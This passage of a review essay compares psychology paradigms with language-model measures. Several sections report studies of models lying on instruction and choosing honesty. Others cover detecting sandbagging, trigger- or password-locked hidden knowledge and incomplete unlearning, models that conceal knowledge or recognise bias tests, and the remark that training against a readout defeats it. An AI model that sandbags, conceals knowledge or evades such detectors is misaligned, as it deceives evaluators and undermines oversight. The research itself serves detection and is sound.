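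But about 39 per cent of the trials Claude answered were about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, so a theme that covered only thoughts about social bias could hardly have reached 88 per cent overall. The theme probably also captured Claude's general way of writing, so it can't be used to tell whether thoughts about stereotypes lengthened Claude's traces in the gender tests. Lee and Lai point out that the other models rarely touched on the theme and still wrote more under the incompatible rule. Thoughts about bias are therefore not necessary for the usual effect, but this doesn't explain Claude's reversal.

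### Bias scores with reasoning switched on

If written reasoning can include second thoughts about a stereotype, it should also change a model's answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested this with Bai and colleagues' pairing task, using 15 stereotypes and 50 runs of each. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's average bias score fell from 0.589 to 0.181. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score barely changed, from 0.519 to 0.491. Llama 3.3's score also barely changed, though it reasoned only because it was prompted to. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.130 and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default, scored 0.413, but these are different models, so the gap may have other causes.

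Apsel and Jones then repeated the task with words that have no social content. "Cause" and "restore" are both neutral in meaning, but "cause" tends to occur near words like "damage" and "restore" near words like "peace". Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency, and in the GPT and Claude models the scores rose slightly, though not significantly. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken associations in general.

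Apsel and Jones suggest that it brings in values that models learned during training. The model may also recognise a test of bias and balance its answers, which would also lower the score. Both explanations fit the detailed results. Across all the models, scores fell most for two well-known stereotypes, those linking race with guilt and gender with careers. They hardly changed for skin tone and body weight, where words such as "dark" and "thin" have many other uses. Apsel and Jones caution that a lower score does not necessarily mean that a model is less biased in other situations.

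These results make token counts harder to interpret as a measure of bias. A model might write 300 extra tokens to set a stereotype aside and then give perfectly balanced pairings, so it would look biased by its token count even though its answers were unbiased.

### Word distances and 800,000 people

Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, compared models directly with human IAT response times. They used data from 802,070 people in the United States and Britain who had taken the gender and career test, and tested 25 language models in 675 variants. Some models were simple counts of neighbouring words, others were word2vec models, which learn one vector per word from its neighbours, and 12 were large language models from the Llama and Mistral families. For every pairing of a test word with a category, they compared the distance between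 the two words' vectors with people's average response time.

If associations speed people up, shorter distances should go with faster responses. Most of the older models showed this. The large language models had the strongest correlations on average (0.459, ignoring the sign, and up to 0.659), but their shorter distances went with slower responses. Porshnev and colleagues link this to the mixture of names and common nouns in the test. People respond faster to names, and the large models place names closer to the category words. As stated, this would make shorter distances go with faster responses, so it doesn't explain the reversal.

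The number of people makes each average response time very precise, but all the results come from one set of names and nouns. A correlation over so few words can depend on a difference between the two kinds of word that is unrelated to gender. Analysing single trials partly helps, because it keeps the variation between responses. *Testing for the Role of Linguistic Distributional Knowledge* (Porshnev, Wingfield and colleagues, 2026) did this with 4.7 million trials from 42,849 people and found that older models such as word2vec generally matched human behaviour better than large language models.

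None of these models wrote any reasoning, so the comparison doesn't test Lee and Lai's measure. But it shows that a strong correlation with IAT times is weak evidence of a shared process unless it also has the expected sign. A similar analysis of token counts would test whether the names that take people longest also get the longest reasoning traces.

### Whether the word "implicit" fits

Psychologists use "implicit" to describe either a process that is automatic, unintended or hard to control, or a measure that does not ask people for their opinion. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) compares the attitudes of people and models to Straattaal, a Dutch street language that mixes in words from several migrant communities. People took an IAT, models did Bai and colleagues' pairing task, and both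 did the same rating task. People and models linked Straattaal with a migration background on both measures. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that the underlying process determines whether an attitude is implicit, and that for models the term currently describes only the method.

By that standard, Lee and Lai's measure is implicit only in the sense of being indirect. They defend the term by arguing that the human IAT mainly captures efficient processing, and that fewer tokens mean greater efficiency. But a short trace is still written deliberation. In their example of a typical response, the model restates the rule, notes that Steve is probably a man's name, and concludes that he belongs under "career". Participants in the human test have to respond too quickly to reason this way, while the models had no time pressure. It would be more accurate to describe the result as extra reasoning under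 an incompatible rule.

The word "implicit" would be easier to defend for an effect that appears before the model has written anything. Researchers could test for one by giving gpt-oss-20b or Qwen-3 the same prompts without the reasoning and measuring the log-odds of the correct category over the other one. If the incompatible rule lowered these log-odds more than a neutral rule did, the association would be affecting the answer without any written deliberation.

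## The concealed information test and the cost of lying

Psychologists have also adapted the Implicit Association Test to detect lies. A suspect sorts statements instead of faces and words. Some statements are plainly true or false, and others describe two rival accounts of an evening, such as robbing a bank and going to the cinema. Someone who robbed the bank should respond faster when statements about the robbery share a key with the true statements. This is one of several tests that use response times to detect lies. They rely on the theory that lying takes more mental work, because a liar has to hold back the truth and come up with a substitute.

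### How much longer a lie takes

*Lying Takes Time*, by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, combined 114 computerised experiments with a total of 3,307 participants. On average, people took 115 milliseconds longer to lie than to tell the truth. The average standardised effect, d, which is the difference divided by its standard deviation across people, was 1.26, or 1.05 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. If the differences follow a normal curve, a d of 1.05 means that about 85 per cent of people are slower when they lie. But these differences are between averages over many answers, so one slow answer is weak evidence of a lie. *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) found that observers nevertheless tend to judge slow answers as insincere.

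The effect also depends on favourable conditions. Two earlier reviews of lying in interviews, where researchers often used stopwatches and took few measurements, found effects of only 0.02 and 0.13. Suchotzki and colleagues separately analysed 17 experiments in which participants had learned how the test works or how to beat it, and found an effect of 0.13, which was not significantly different from zero. A suspect can beat such a test by slowing down their truthful answers.

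It is less clear which part of lying takes the extra time. One theory divides lying into recalling the truth, deciding whether to deceive, making up the lie and delivering it. In most experiments, the experimenter makes the decision. In *Telling Lies* (Williams, Bott and colleagues, 2013), people saw a coloured square and named either its colour or a false one. Lying added more time when the experimenters told people to lie than when people chose to, and more when there were several false colours to choose from than when there was only one. Some of the delay therefore comes from following an instruction and choosing among possible lies.

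Extra mental work does not reliably widen the gap in response time between lies and truthful answers. In the second experiment of *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception* (Brennan and Hutchison, 2025), 155 students answered short personal questions while remembering a pattern of dots. With an easy pattern, lies took 2,089 milliseconds and truths took 1,634. A harder pattern left the gap about the same, though it had widened the gap in a smaller first experiment. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying* (2018), a meta-analysis, found that extra mental work slightly narrows the gap by slowing truthful answers.

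### The true detail among decoys

The concealed information test, which dates from 1959, is designed to detect whether a person recognises something, not whether they are lying. Suppose only the burglar and the police know that a brooch was stolen. The examiner asks what was stolen and names a brooch, a ring, a watch, a bracelet and a necklace. All five are equally plausible to an innocent person, whose strongest response will be to the brooch about one time in five. With six such questions, an innocent person has only a 1.7 per cent chance of responding most strongly to the true detail at least four times. The burglar should reach that score far more often. The reasoning fails if the details have appeared in the news or the burglar never noticed them.

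Most versions of the test measure the strength of a response. *Memory detection with the Concealed Information Test* (Meijer, Klein Selle and colleagues) found effect sizes of 1.55 for skin conductance, 1.11 for breathing, 0.89 for heart rate and 1.89 for the P300, a change in the brain's electrical activity that appears about 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person sees something relevant. *Decoding deception with the P300* (Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner) later found an effect size of 1.59 for the P300 from 54 studies.

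Knappe and colleagues recommend a protocol in which participants press a key for "seen" after every item, whether it is the true detail or a decoy. Participants don't have to lie, yet the effects are larger than in the older protocol, where they deny knowing the detail. This is good evidence that the test responds to recognition. People can still cheat by raising their response to the decoys, for example by pressing a finger whenever one appears.

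In the response-time version, people press "no" for both the true detail and the decoys. They press "yes" only for a few items they learned beforehand, so they have to read every item. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* describes an early experiment with a staged crime that correctly classified 89 per cent of the guilty participants. Suchotzki and colleagues found that people took only 49 milliseconds longer on average to respond to the true detail. The delay is consistent, with an effect size of 1.30. The effect size was 1.60 for details important to the person, such as their own name, and 0.74 for less important ones.

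### Models that lie on instruction

Counting reasoning tokens is a direct way to test whether lying takes a model more reasoning than telling the truth. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, gave three models 210 questions with four possible answers each. They told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter", someone who answers without caring whether the answer is true. They expected the bullshitter role to need the fewest tokens, since it requires neither finding the truth nor suppressing it.

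The table gives the typical length of a trace relative to the truth-teller's, and the share of correct answers in the indifferent role.

| Model | Liar's trace | Indifferent trace | Correct when indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 e4b | 1.11 times | 1.10 times | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.04 times | 2.07 times | 76.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 3.13 times | 4.05 times | 41.2% |

Lying took more tokens than telling the truth in all three models. Gemma's figures exclude runs without reasoning, which made up 28.4 per cent of its truthful runs but 5.8 per cent of its lies, so they understate the difference.

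But the indifferent role took about as many tokens as lying, or more. The clearest case is gpt-oss-120b, which gave the correct answer in three quarters of the indifferent runs and still wrote twice as much as the truth-teller. If those correct answers had been as short as the truth-teller's, the remaining traces would have had to be about 20 times as long to make up the difference. Most of the extra text therefore probably comes from something other than producing a falsehood.

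The traces suggest some possible reasons for their extra length when models lie. Models wrote about what their role required, checked their answer against it, and sometimes raised the possibility that the instruction was a safety test. A liar also had three acceptable answers, while a truth-teller had only one, and having more possible lies slows people down too. A useful control would be a rule such as "always give the letter after the correct one". The model would have to find the truth and then give a false answer, without playing a liar or choosing among several falsehoods. If this rule produced much shorter traces than the liar's role, the role or the choice would account for much of the extra length.

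Morales and colleagues compare averages and do not claim to have a lie detector. They also tested only lies they prompted the model to tell. No good latency test yet exists for deception that a model chooses for itself, and any test based on token counts would miss computation that the model does without writing tokens.

### More reasoning and more honest choices

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning makes models more likely to choose honesty. In one of its dilemmas, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced. The model has to recommend either giving the teammate credit or accepting the praise, and the researchers varied how much money honesty would cost. They measured the model's preference either immediately or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning.

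Without reasoning, the models chose honesty about 80 per cent of the time, and they generally became more honest the longer they reasoned. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with research in which people tend to become less honest when they have time to think.

Yuan and colleagues fixed the amount of reasoning and measured the model's choice, whereas a timing test for lies fixes whether the answer is true and measures how long it takes. When the model recommends accepting the praise, it may be giving its actual preference rather than lying. In terms of the theory of human lying, the experiment concerns the decision to deceive, not the work of making up or delivering a lie. A model could choose honesty more often after long reasoning and still lie quickly when it did lie.

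Yuan and colleagues argue that the content of the reasoning explains only part of the effect. They had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read traces without the final decision and predict the recommendation. It identified 97 per cent of the honest cases but only 53 per cent of the deceptive ones, which they describe as no better than chance. That description is too pessimistic, because Gemini wrongly predicted deception for only 3 per cent of the honest traces. In a balanced sample, its predictions of deception were therefore right about 95 per cent of the time. The traces contain considerable information, but Gemini tended to predict honesty when the signs were unclear.

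Their alternative explanation is that deceptive answers are unstable, so a model moving through internal states as it reasons tends to end in an honest one. Deceptive answers changed more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, repeated the run or added noise to the internal state. Some of this difference would appear even if deceptive answers were not especially unstable. If a model chose honesty at random in 80 per cent of runs, a deceptive answer would change on 80 per cent of repeats and an honest one on only 20 per cent. A comparison within reasoning traces provides better evidence. The researchers balanced the number of traces that switched in each direction, and found that the preference for honesty lasted for more sentences at a time than the preference for deception.

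The effect also doesn't seem to extend to every kind of dishonesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested Qwen models that often give false answers about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Turning reasoning on did not significantly change the models' honesty. Their training favours the false answers, so they may have no honest default for reasoning to restore.

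### Reading which answer a model recognises

A model may give a wrong answer because it is hiding the right one or because it never learned it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the concealed information test to tell these cases apart. The correct answer to a multiple-choice question serves as the true detail, and the other options serve as decoys. The method measures response strength instead of response time, where strength is how far the model's internal state for each option points in a particular direction.

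Dingeto records the state at the last token of every option. To find the direction, he uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no instruction to hide anything:

w = average over questions of [state of the correct option − average state of the other options].

The score of option j on a new question is then

r_j = x_j · w,

where x_j is the option's state and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises.

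Real states contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. In one known question, the correct option has the state (3, 1) and the others have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The others average (1, 1), so the difference is (2, 0). A second known question gives a difference of (1, 2), and averaging the two differences gives the direction w = (1.5, 1). The model is then asked to name the largest planet.

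| Option | State | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | (1, 1) | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| Jupiter | (3, 2) | 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 |
| Venus | (2, 0) | 3 + 0 = 3 |

Jupiter scores highest on the readout, which marks it as the option the model recognises. If the model answers "Mars", its answer scores 4 points lower than Jupiter, and Dingeto uses this gap to detect concealment. If the model answers "Jupiter", the gap is zero.

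Eight models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families were told to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The readout identified the correct answer in 70 to 87 per cent of cases. On questions the models could not answer, it did so in 28 to 40 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. In Gemma 2 9B, the signal was strongest in the middle of the network and weak near the output. The method can be sensitive to the scale of the numbers in a model's internal state. In Gemma 3, a few very large numbers dominated the score, and accuracy rose from 39 to 74 per cent only after Dingeto put all the numbers on a common scale.

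To test whether the recognition direction affects the answer, Dingeto added it to the state at a wrong option. Gemma 2 then chose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. Adding the direction that directly favours the option's letter at the output had no effect. The recognition direction can therefore influence the choice, though adding it usually did not change the answer. Dingeto does not claim that the direction is necessary, and steering can exaggerate a direction's normal role, as Che and Li's work on known-entity features illustrates.

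### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

The test would be most useful in safety audits. A model may deliberately underperform when tested for dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers also use further training, known as unlearning, to try to remove hazardous knowledge, and they need to know whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

Dingeto compared models that hide knowledge with models trained to unlearn it. The hiding models included one trained to answer correctly only after a trigger and two from other researchers, one that needs a password and one that went through circuit breaking, a kind of training meant to block harmful answers. The unlearning methods were RMU, which misdirects the model's internal states for the unwanted material, and NPO, which trains the model to disfavour the unwanted answers. The table gives the share of questions on which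 the readout found the correct option.

| Model and treatment | Before unlearning | After treatment | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, hides answers without a trigger | – | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, hides answers without a password | – | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, circuit-broken | – | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5, RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
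| Qwen 2.5, NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The contrast is large. A high score is good evidence that the knowledge remains, but a low score may mean that the model never had the knowledge, that unlearning removed it, or that the state is too distorted to read. Distortion is a particular concern with RMU, which distorts the same kind of state that the readout uses. The drop after NPO suggests that such distortion isn't the whole explanation, although NPO lowered the score only to 0.51 in another model, Zephyr.

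Other researchers have restored much of the supposedly removed ability with a little further training. Dingeto accepts this and counts knowledge as removed if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back. By that standard, a model can pass the audit even if someone with access to its weights could easily recover the knowledge.

The damage also spread to subjects that weren't targeted. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, its score fell to 0.34, but biology also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 and chemistry from 0.76 to 0.51. He correctly describes these two subjects as still readable, but biology lost about a quarter of its correct readings and chemistry about a third.

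Detecting concealment on individual questions is harder than it appears from the table. In the model with a trigger, when each question with a hidden answer was paired with each question the model could not answer, the one with the hidden answer had the larger gap in about 72 per cent of pairs. The figure was 65 per cent for a detector that used only the model's output probabilities. On the password-locked model, the gap gave 89 per cent and the output probabilities gave 85 per cent, while combining the two detectors gave 93 per cent.

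### Recognition, correctness or plausibility

Dingeto calls the method reference-free because it needs neither a second model known to be honest nor statements labelled true or false. It still needs an answer key for some questions that the model answers honestly, though ten questions worked almost as well as 160. A variant finds a similar direction from how the options differ within each question, but Dingeto still used labels to choose among the candidate directions. The concealment detector also needs a copy of the model from before the sandbagging or unlearning.

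An auditor may not have such a copy, but could instead fit the direction on harmless questions, where there is no reason to expect concealment. Directions transferred well between tests. One fitted on a general-knowledge test found 80 per cent of the correct answers on a test of hazardous knowledge.

It is harder to say what the direction represents, because in the questions used to find it, the correct option is true, is the one the model would choose, and probably also fits the question best. The readout can't simply reflect the model's output, since it finds the right answer when the model gives another. The wording of the options doesn't explain the result either, at least in the model with a trigger, where a comparison based only on text found 30 per cent of the hidden answers and the readout found 82 per cent.

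But the direction could still mark the most plausible answer to the question. The low scores on unknown questions don't rule this out, because the model's best guess on those questions is wrong, so a readout of plausibility would also do badly. The concern is greater when Dingeto uses the model's own written answers as the options. In a model trained to hide such answers, the readout found 74 per cent of them and the text comparison found 68 per cent.

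The human test avoids this problem because a ring is as plausible as a brooch to anyone who doesn't know about the theft. The answer choices in ordinary exam questions aren't equally plausible in this way. A closer adaptation would tell the model in its prompt that a thief took the brooch, instruct it to deny knowing this, and list the brooch among other jewellery. In other runs, the thief would take the ring. The prompt would have to mention all the items equally often, since repetition alone can prime a word. If a direction derived from ordinary questions still picked out the stolen item, that result would be much closer to what psychologists mean by recognition.

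A model trained against the readout can defeat it, so the test is suitable only for models that nobody has trained to evade it.

### Concealment in larger models

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, tried to detect concealment from a model's text alone. They made models conceal knowledge of a subject, such as athletes or wars, and had them write short stories unrelated to it. They then tested whether a classifier could distinguish these stories from those of the unaltered models. This resembles a real audit in which nobody knows what a model might be concealing.

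The classifier detected concealment produced by training with about 98 per cent accuracy, apparently because the training made the models more repetitive and less fluent. It detected concealment produced by a prompt with only about 63 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance for Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though the classifier had been trained on text from the same model. Within the Qwen 3 family, prompted concealment also became harder to detect as model size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

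Ashok and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at concealing knowledge. Another explanation is that larger models follow the instruction more precisely. If a model is told to hide what it knows about athletes, an unrelated story doesn't require that knowledge, so a capable model should write the same story it would without the instruction.

These findings don't contradict Dingeto's, because he reads internal states and asks directly about the hidden subject. His results also point to a weakness of relying on outputs. As Gemma 2 gave its wrong answers with more confidence, the share of pairs ranked correctly by a detector based on output probabilities fell from 99 to 68 per cent, while the internal readout stayed near 95 per cent. But Gemma 2 has only 9 billion parameters, and neither study shows whether internal readouts still work in models above 70 billion.

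Casademunt and colleagues' censored models offer a more natural test, since nobody trained them to hide knowledge for an experiment. The researchers closely studied two Qwen 3 models, the larger with 32 billion parameters. They showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was false. The models judged this almost as accurately as an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run. Asking the model requires no access to its internals, but it works only if the model is more honest when judging its answer than when giving it.

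## Which inferences carry over from people to models

Each of the nine adaptations takes an argument from research on people and replaces the human measure with one from a model. The table lists each argument with the most serious rival explanation.

| Paradigm | Human measure | Model substitute | Intended conclusion | Strongest rival explanation | Tested by an intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
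| Competing answers | Response time | Settling depth | The model overcomes a tempting wrong answer | One gradual process, or early readouts that favour famous names | No |
| Problem difficulty | Time to solve | Reasoning tokens | Hard problems cost people and models similar effort | Training taught the model how much to write | Partly: removing the text barely changed accuracy on most tasks |
| Word frequency | Reading time | Surprisal and layer readouts | The model guesses common words first | The readout itself falls back on common words | Not for this claim |
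| Words and names | Yes/no judgements | Probabilities, probes and features | The model recognises words and known names | Token counts, or familiarity that rarely controls the answer | Yes: very large changes had strong effects, natural-sized ones weak effects |
| Sentence structure | Choice of structure | Probability of a target sentence | The model represents structure separately from words | Copying from the prime | No |
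| Word meaning | Time to recognise a target | Surprisal after a prime | One word activates related ones | Words that often occur together, or copying | Partly: disabling some attention heads reduced the effect of repeated words |
| Stroop task | Naming time and errors | Accuracy or log-odds under conflict | A learned habit competes with the instruction | A misread task, or priming by the conflicting word | Yes, in five small models |
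| Implicit Association Test | Sorting time | Reasoning tokens | An association makes the opposite rule harder | The opposite rule looks like a mistake or a test | No |
| Concealed information test | Response time or strength | Score of each option in the internal state | The model recognises an answer it hides | The score marks plausible answers | Partly: adding the direction sometimes changed the answer |

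Where researchers have intervened, the result has often narrowed the original claim, as it did for the features that mark known and unknown names.

### Longer processing without an added stage

Donders assumed that a slower response contains an extra processing step. A transformer has the same number of layers however hard the question is, so if its answer settles only in a late layer, that could at most mean that the later layers did more of the processing.

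In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested whether later layers build on earlier ones. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on mathematical word problems and measured how much the contributions of the later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had much less effect on the layers after it than skipping one in the first half. Yet layers in the second half were about as important for the final prediction as those in the first half. The late layers run one after another, but most of them apparently adjust the prediction without building on each other's results.

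To compare easy and hard questions, they calculated a depth score,

d = Σ ℓ e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ,

where e_ℓ is the effect that skipping layer ℓ has on later computation. The score should rise if harder questions rely more on late layers. It did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. There were only 20 examples at each level, so the test could have missed a small increase.

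This seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues, who conclude that easier tasks need fewer layers, and Hu and colleagues, who found that models settled on an answer in later layers when a question had a tempting wrong answer. But a layer readout shows where an answer becomes readable, while skipping a layer shows what the rest of the network loses without it. An answer can become readable late because many layers each add a little to its score, without any extra stage of processing.

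One of Hu and colleagues' results also counts against a separate corrective stage. In the gender and syllogism tasks, models settled on an answer later for the conflicting items, but the reversal from the wrong answer to the right one was no larger than for the other items. If conflict triggered a correction, both measures should have increased.

Layer numbers are also hard to compare between models. Csordás and colleagues predicted the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seems to spread similar computation over more layers, so settling at layer 20 of 40 may correspond to settling at layer 10 of 20. This fixed use of depth isn't inevitable, since small models they trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation.

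Information that appears in an earlier layer does not necessarily belong to an earlier stage of processing. Li found that grammatical errors produced unusual internal states in earlier layers than errors of meaning did. The model could be analysing grammar first and passing the result on, or it could be running two separate processes, one of which becomes detectable sooner. Gupta and colleagues' experiment with swapped internal states is better evidence of ordered steps, because the effect of a swap depended on the layer.

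### Effects that add on one scale only

Sternberg's additive-factors method relies on the durations of successive stages adding up to a total time. Surprisal has no such property, so whether two factors add or interact can depend on the scale.

Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.40. Spelling errors in the context halve that probability, an unusual topic also halves it, and both together reduce it to 0.10. The spelling errors raise surprisal by 1 bit with either topic, so the two factors are additive when measured in bits. But the errors lower the probability by 0.20 with the usual topic and by only 0.10 with the unusual one, so the factors interact when measured in probabilities. From the same four results, a researcher would infer separate stages when using bits and a shared stage when using probabilities.

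Settling depth has a different problem, because it can't exceed the number of layers. Suppose a 32-layer model normally settles at layer 15, and each of two factors delays settling by 10 layers. Together they can't delay it by 20, since the model has no layer 35, and the resulting interaction would come from that limit.

Reasoning tokens come closest to what the method requires, because the tokens a model writes for successive steps add up. For example, an arithmetic problem might take 200 tokens, with a distracting sentence adding 100, a third number adding 200, and both together adding 300. These effects are additive in raw token counts, but they interact after the usual logarithmic transformation, because the distraction multiplies the length of the shorter trace by 1.5 and that of the longer one by only 1.25. A test for separate stages should therefore use raw counts.

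### Primes that do not fade

In people, how priming fades over time helps to separate lingering activation from learning. A model's context, however, keeps the prime word for word, so elapsed time has no effect and there is no decay over time to measure. If a researcher sends the target a week after the prime, with the same text and model version, the model computes the same probabilities, apart from tiny numerical differences.

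Distance in the text can still matter. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that early material can drop out as the context fills up. But nothing in the model fades with time, so if a prime loses influence, the cause must be the text in between or the prime's position. This makes the loss easier to interpret in models than in people, who usually take in new material as time passes.

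Memory tasks show how much it matters that the text stays available. Hou and colleagues left the material in the models' context and compared them with people who had to remember it. Models repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people. When the task was to reverse a list of three digits, models scored 61 per cent and people 96 per cent. In a word-learning task, models reproduced 13.5 of 16 words in the first round and did not improve over the next four, while people started at 7.2 and gained about 1.5 words per round. The models' scores reflect how well they copy and rearrange visible text, and Hou and colleagues do not treat these scores as measures of memory.

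Priming in context is evidence that earlier text changed the response to later text, but not that the prime caused a lasting change in the model.

### Speed and accuracy

People who hurry make more mistakes, so psychologists interpret response times together with error rates. *An information-theoretic model of shallow and deep language comprehension* (2024) extends this tradeoff between speed and accuracy to ordinary reading. In its model, readers extract more information from a sentence the longer they process it. They choose how deeply to process it by balancing accuracy against effort, so they sometimes settle for a quick but wrong interpretation.

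An ordinary forward pass does not trade speed for accuracy. If researchers read the answer at layer 10 instead of layer 30, accuracy will usually be lower, and a plot of accuracy against depth may look like a human speed–accuracy curve, but the researchers chose where to stop. Some other networks do control this trade-off. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) describes one that learns how many steps to take on each input, with a penalty for additional steps, and compares the number of steps with the number of logic gates in a problem.

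Reasoning models can also use more or less computation, but the average length of a trace doesn't show whether all of it was necessary. To test this, researchers could limit the number of reasoning tokens and compare accuracy. Suppose that, with a limit of 50 tokens, a model sorts 95 per cent of words correctly under a rule that fits a stereotype and 80 per cent under the opposite rule, but with a limit of 200 it reaches 95 per cent under both. The opposite rule then requires more computation for the same accuracy. If the model had already reached 95 per cent under both rules with 50 tokens, any longer traces under the opposite rule would be unnecessary for that accuracy. A strict limit can itself cause errors by stopping the model mid-calculation, so researchers would also need to test a neutral rule under the same limit.

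### What counts as a participant

In the Implicit Association Test that Oldenhof and colleagues gave to people, each participant sorted 192 items in the combined blocks, and these produced one score. Counting repeated responses as separate participants is an easier mistake to make with a language model, because a script can send it thousands of prompts in an hour. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes such data as one experimental unit "observed a million times".

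Suppose a researcher tests one model on 20 word pairs, each in 50 wordings, which gives 1,000 prompts. The average effect is 0.20 and the standard deviation across prompts is 1.0. If the prompts were 1,000 independent participants, the standard error would be 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, and the 95 per cent interval would run from 0.14 to 0.26.

But different wordings of the same pair tend to give similar results. Survey researchers correct for this kind of overlap with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also uses:

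DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1).

Here n is the number of prompts per word pair and ρ is the correlation between prompts that share a pair. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 49, or 25.5, so the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.16. The interval, adjusted for having only 20 pairs, runs from about −0.13 to 0.53, so an effect that looked certain could easily be zero.

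Even the wider interval covers only new word pairs given to the same model. Because the experiment tests one model, it provides a single observation about language models in general, however many prompts it includes.

The appropriate unit of analysis depends on the claim. Repeated random samples from one prompt show how much the model's answer to that prompt varies. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, accepts that such samples may be independent draws from the model's distribution, but they all come from the same weights and training, unlike answers from different people. Showing how a model treats a category requires testing many items, and generalizing to language models requires testing many models.

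The reasoning-token version of the Implicit Association Test makes thousands of calls to each model but covers only 323 different names and other items, so the calls may not be independent observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the task a model was trained on, estimates that treating every row of data as independent would inflate one of its sample sizes more than a hundredfold. The paper analyses most results by groups of related prompts, but acknowledges that one set of tests uses a smaller unit, which gives about two and a half times as many observations as its own rule allows.

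Models aren't fully independent. Two sizes of Llama, for example, share much of their training. Hou and colleagues therefore resampled whole families to calculate their intervals, so the 54 models counted as 23 units. With few units, standard corrections can still be too optimistic. *GYROval* puts the false-positive rate at 8 to 12 per cent, instead of the intended 5, for comparisons of 11 to 20 models. In the workflow paper, Lin recommends treating results from fewer than about five independent models as descriptions of those models only.

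### Unstable scores and familiar tests

A large sample doesn't help if the score depends on something irrelevant. Hou and colleagues asked models to bet one or two sweets on their own answers, a common way to measure confidence. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. They then repeated the test on 51 models with the bets labelled A and B, trying the labels both ways round. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever amount it stood for. Most of the constant bets therefore reflected a preference for a label.

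Such a preference can be perfectly repeatable. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that a test must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability isn't enough. Low reliability also limits the correlations a researcher can find. As Lin explains in the review, if a test has a reliability of 0.40, its scores can't correlate with anything else at more than √0.40, or about 0.63. In a more encouraging case he describes, Ma and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test to 5,000 neutral words, and the scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text that the models wrote, which gives the scores some meaning outside the test.

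Another problem is that models are trained on text about psychology and may recognise its tests. Researchers use indirect tests because people may adjust their questionnaire answers to suit the experimenter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this reasoning to models trained to avoid expressing bias, and suggests that an indirect test may reveal associations that a direct question would not. This advantage is much smaller if the model recognises the indirect test, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did.

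In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how familiar 21 models were with four well-known questionnaires. The models were almost perfect at identifying which trait an item measures, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. The more advanced models could also tailor their answers to reach a requested score, missing it by an average of 0.1 to 0.2 points per item. Random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

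These abilities don't prove that the models had memorised the questionnaires, because anyone who understands English can see that "reserved" has to do with extraversion. Recall of the wording is better evidence, but the results were mixed. When asked to reproduce items, the average model came no closer to the originals than a general definition of the trait did. GPT-5 came much closer, and it also filled in the missing key word in 79 per cent of items. A model can apparently work out what a test measures even if it has never seen that test, so rewording the test won't necessarily hide its purpose.

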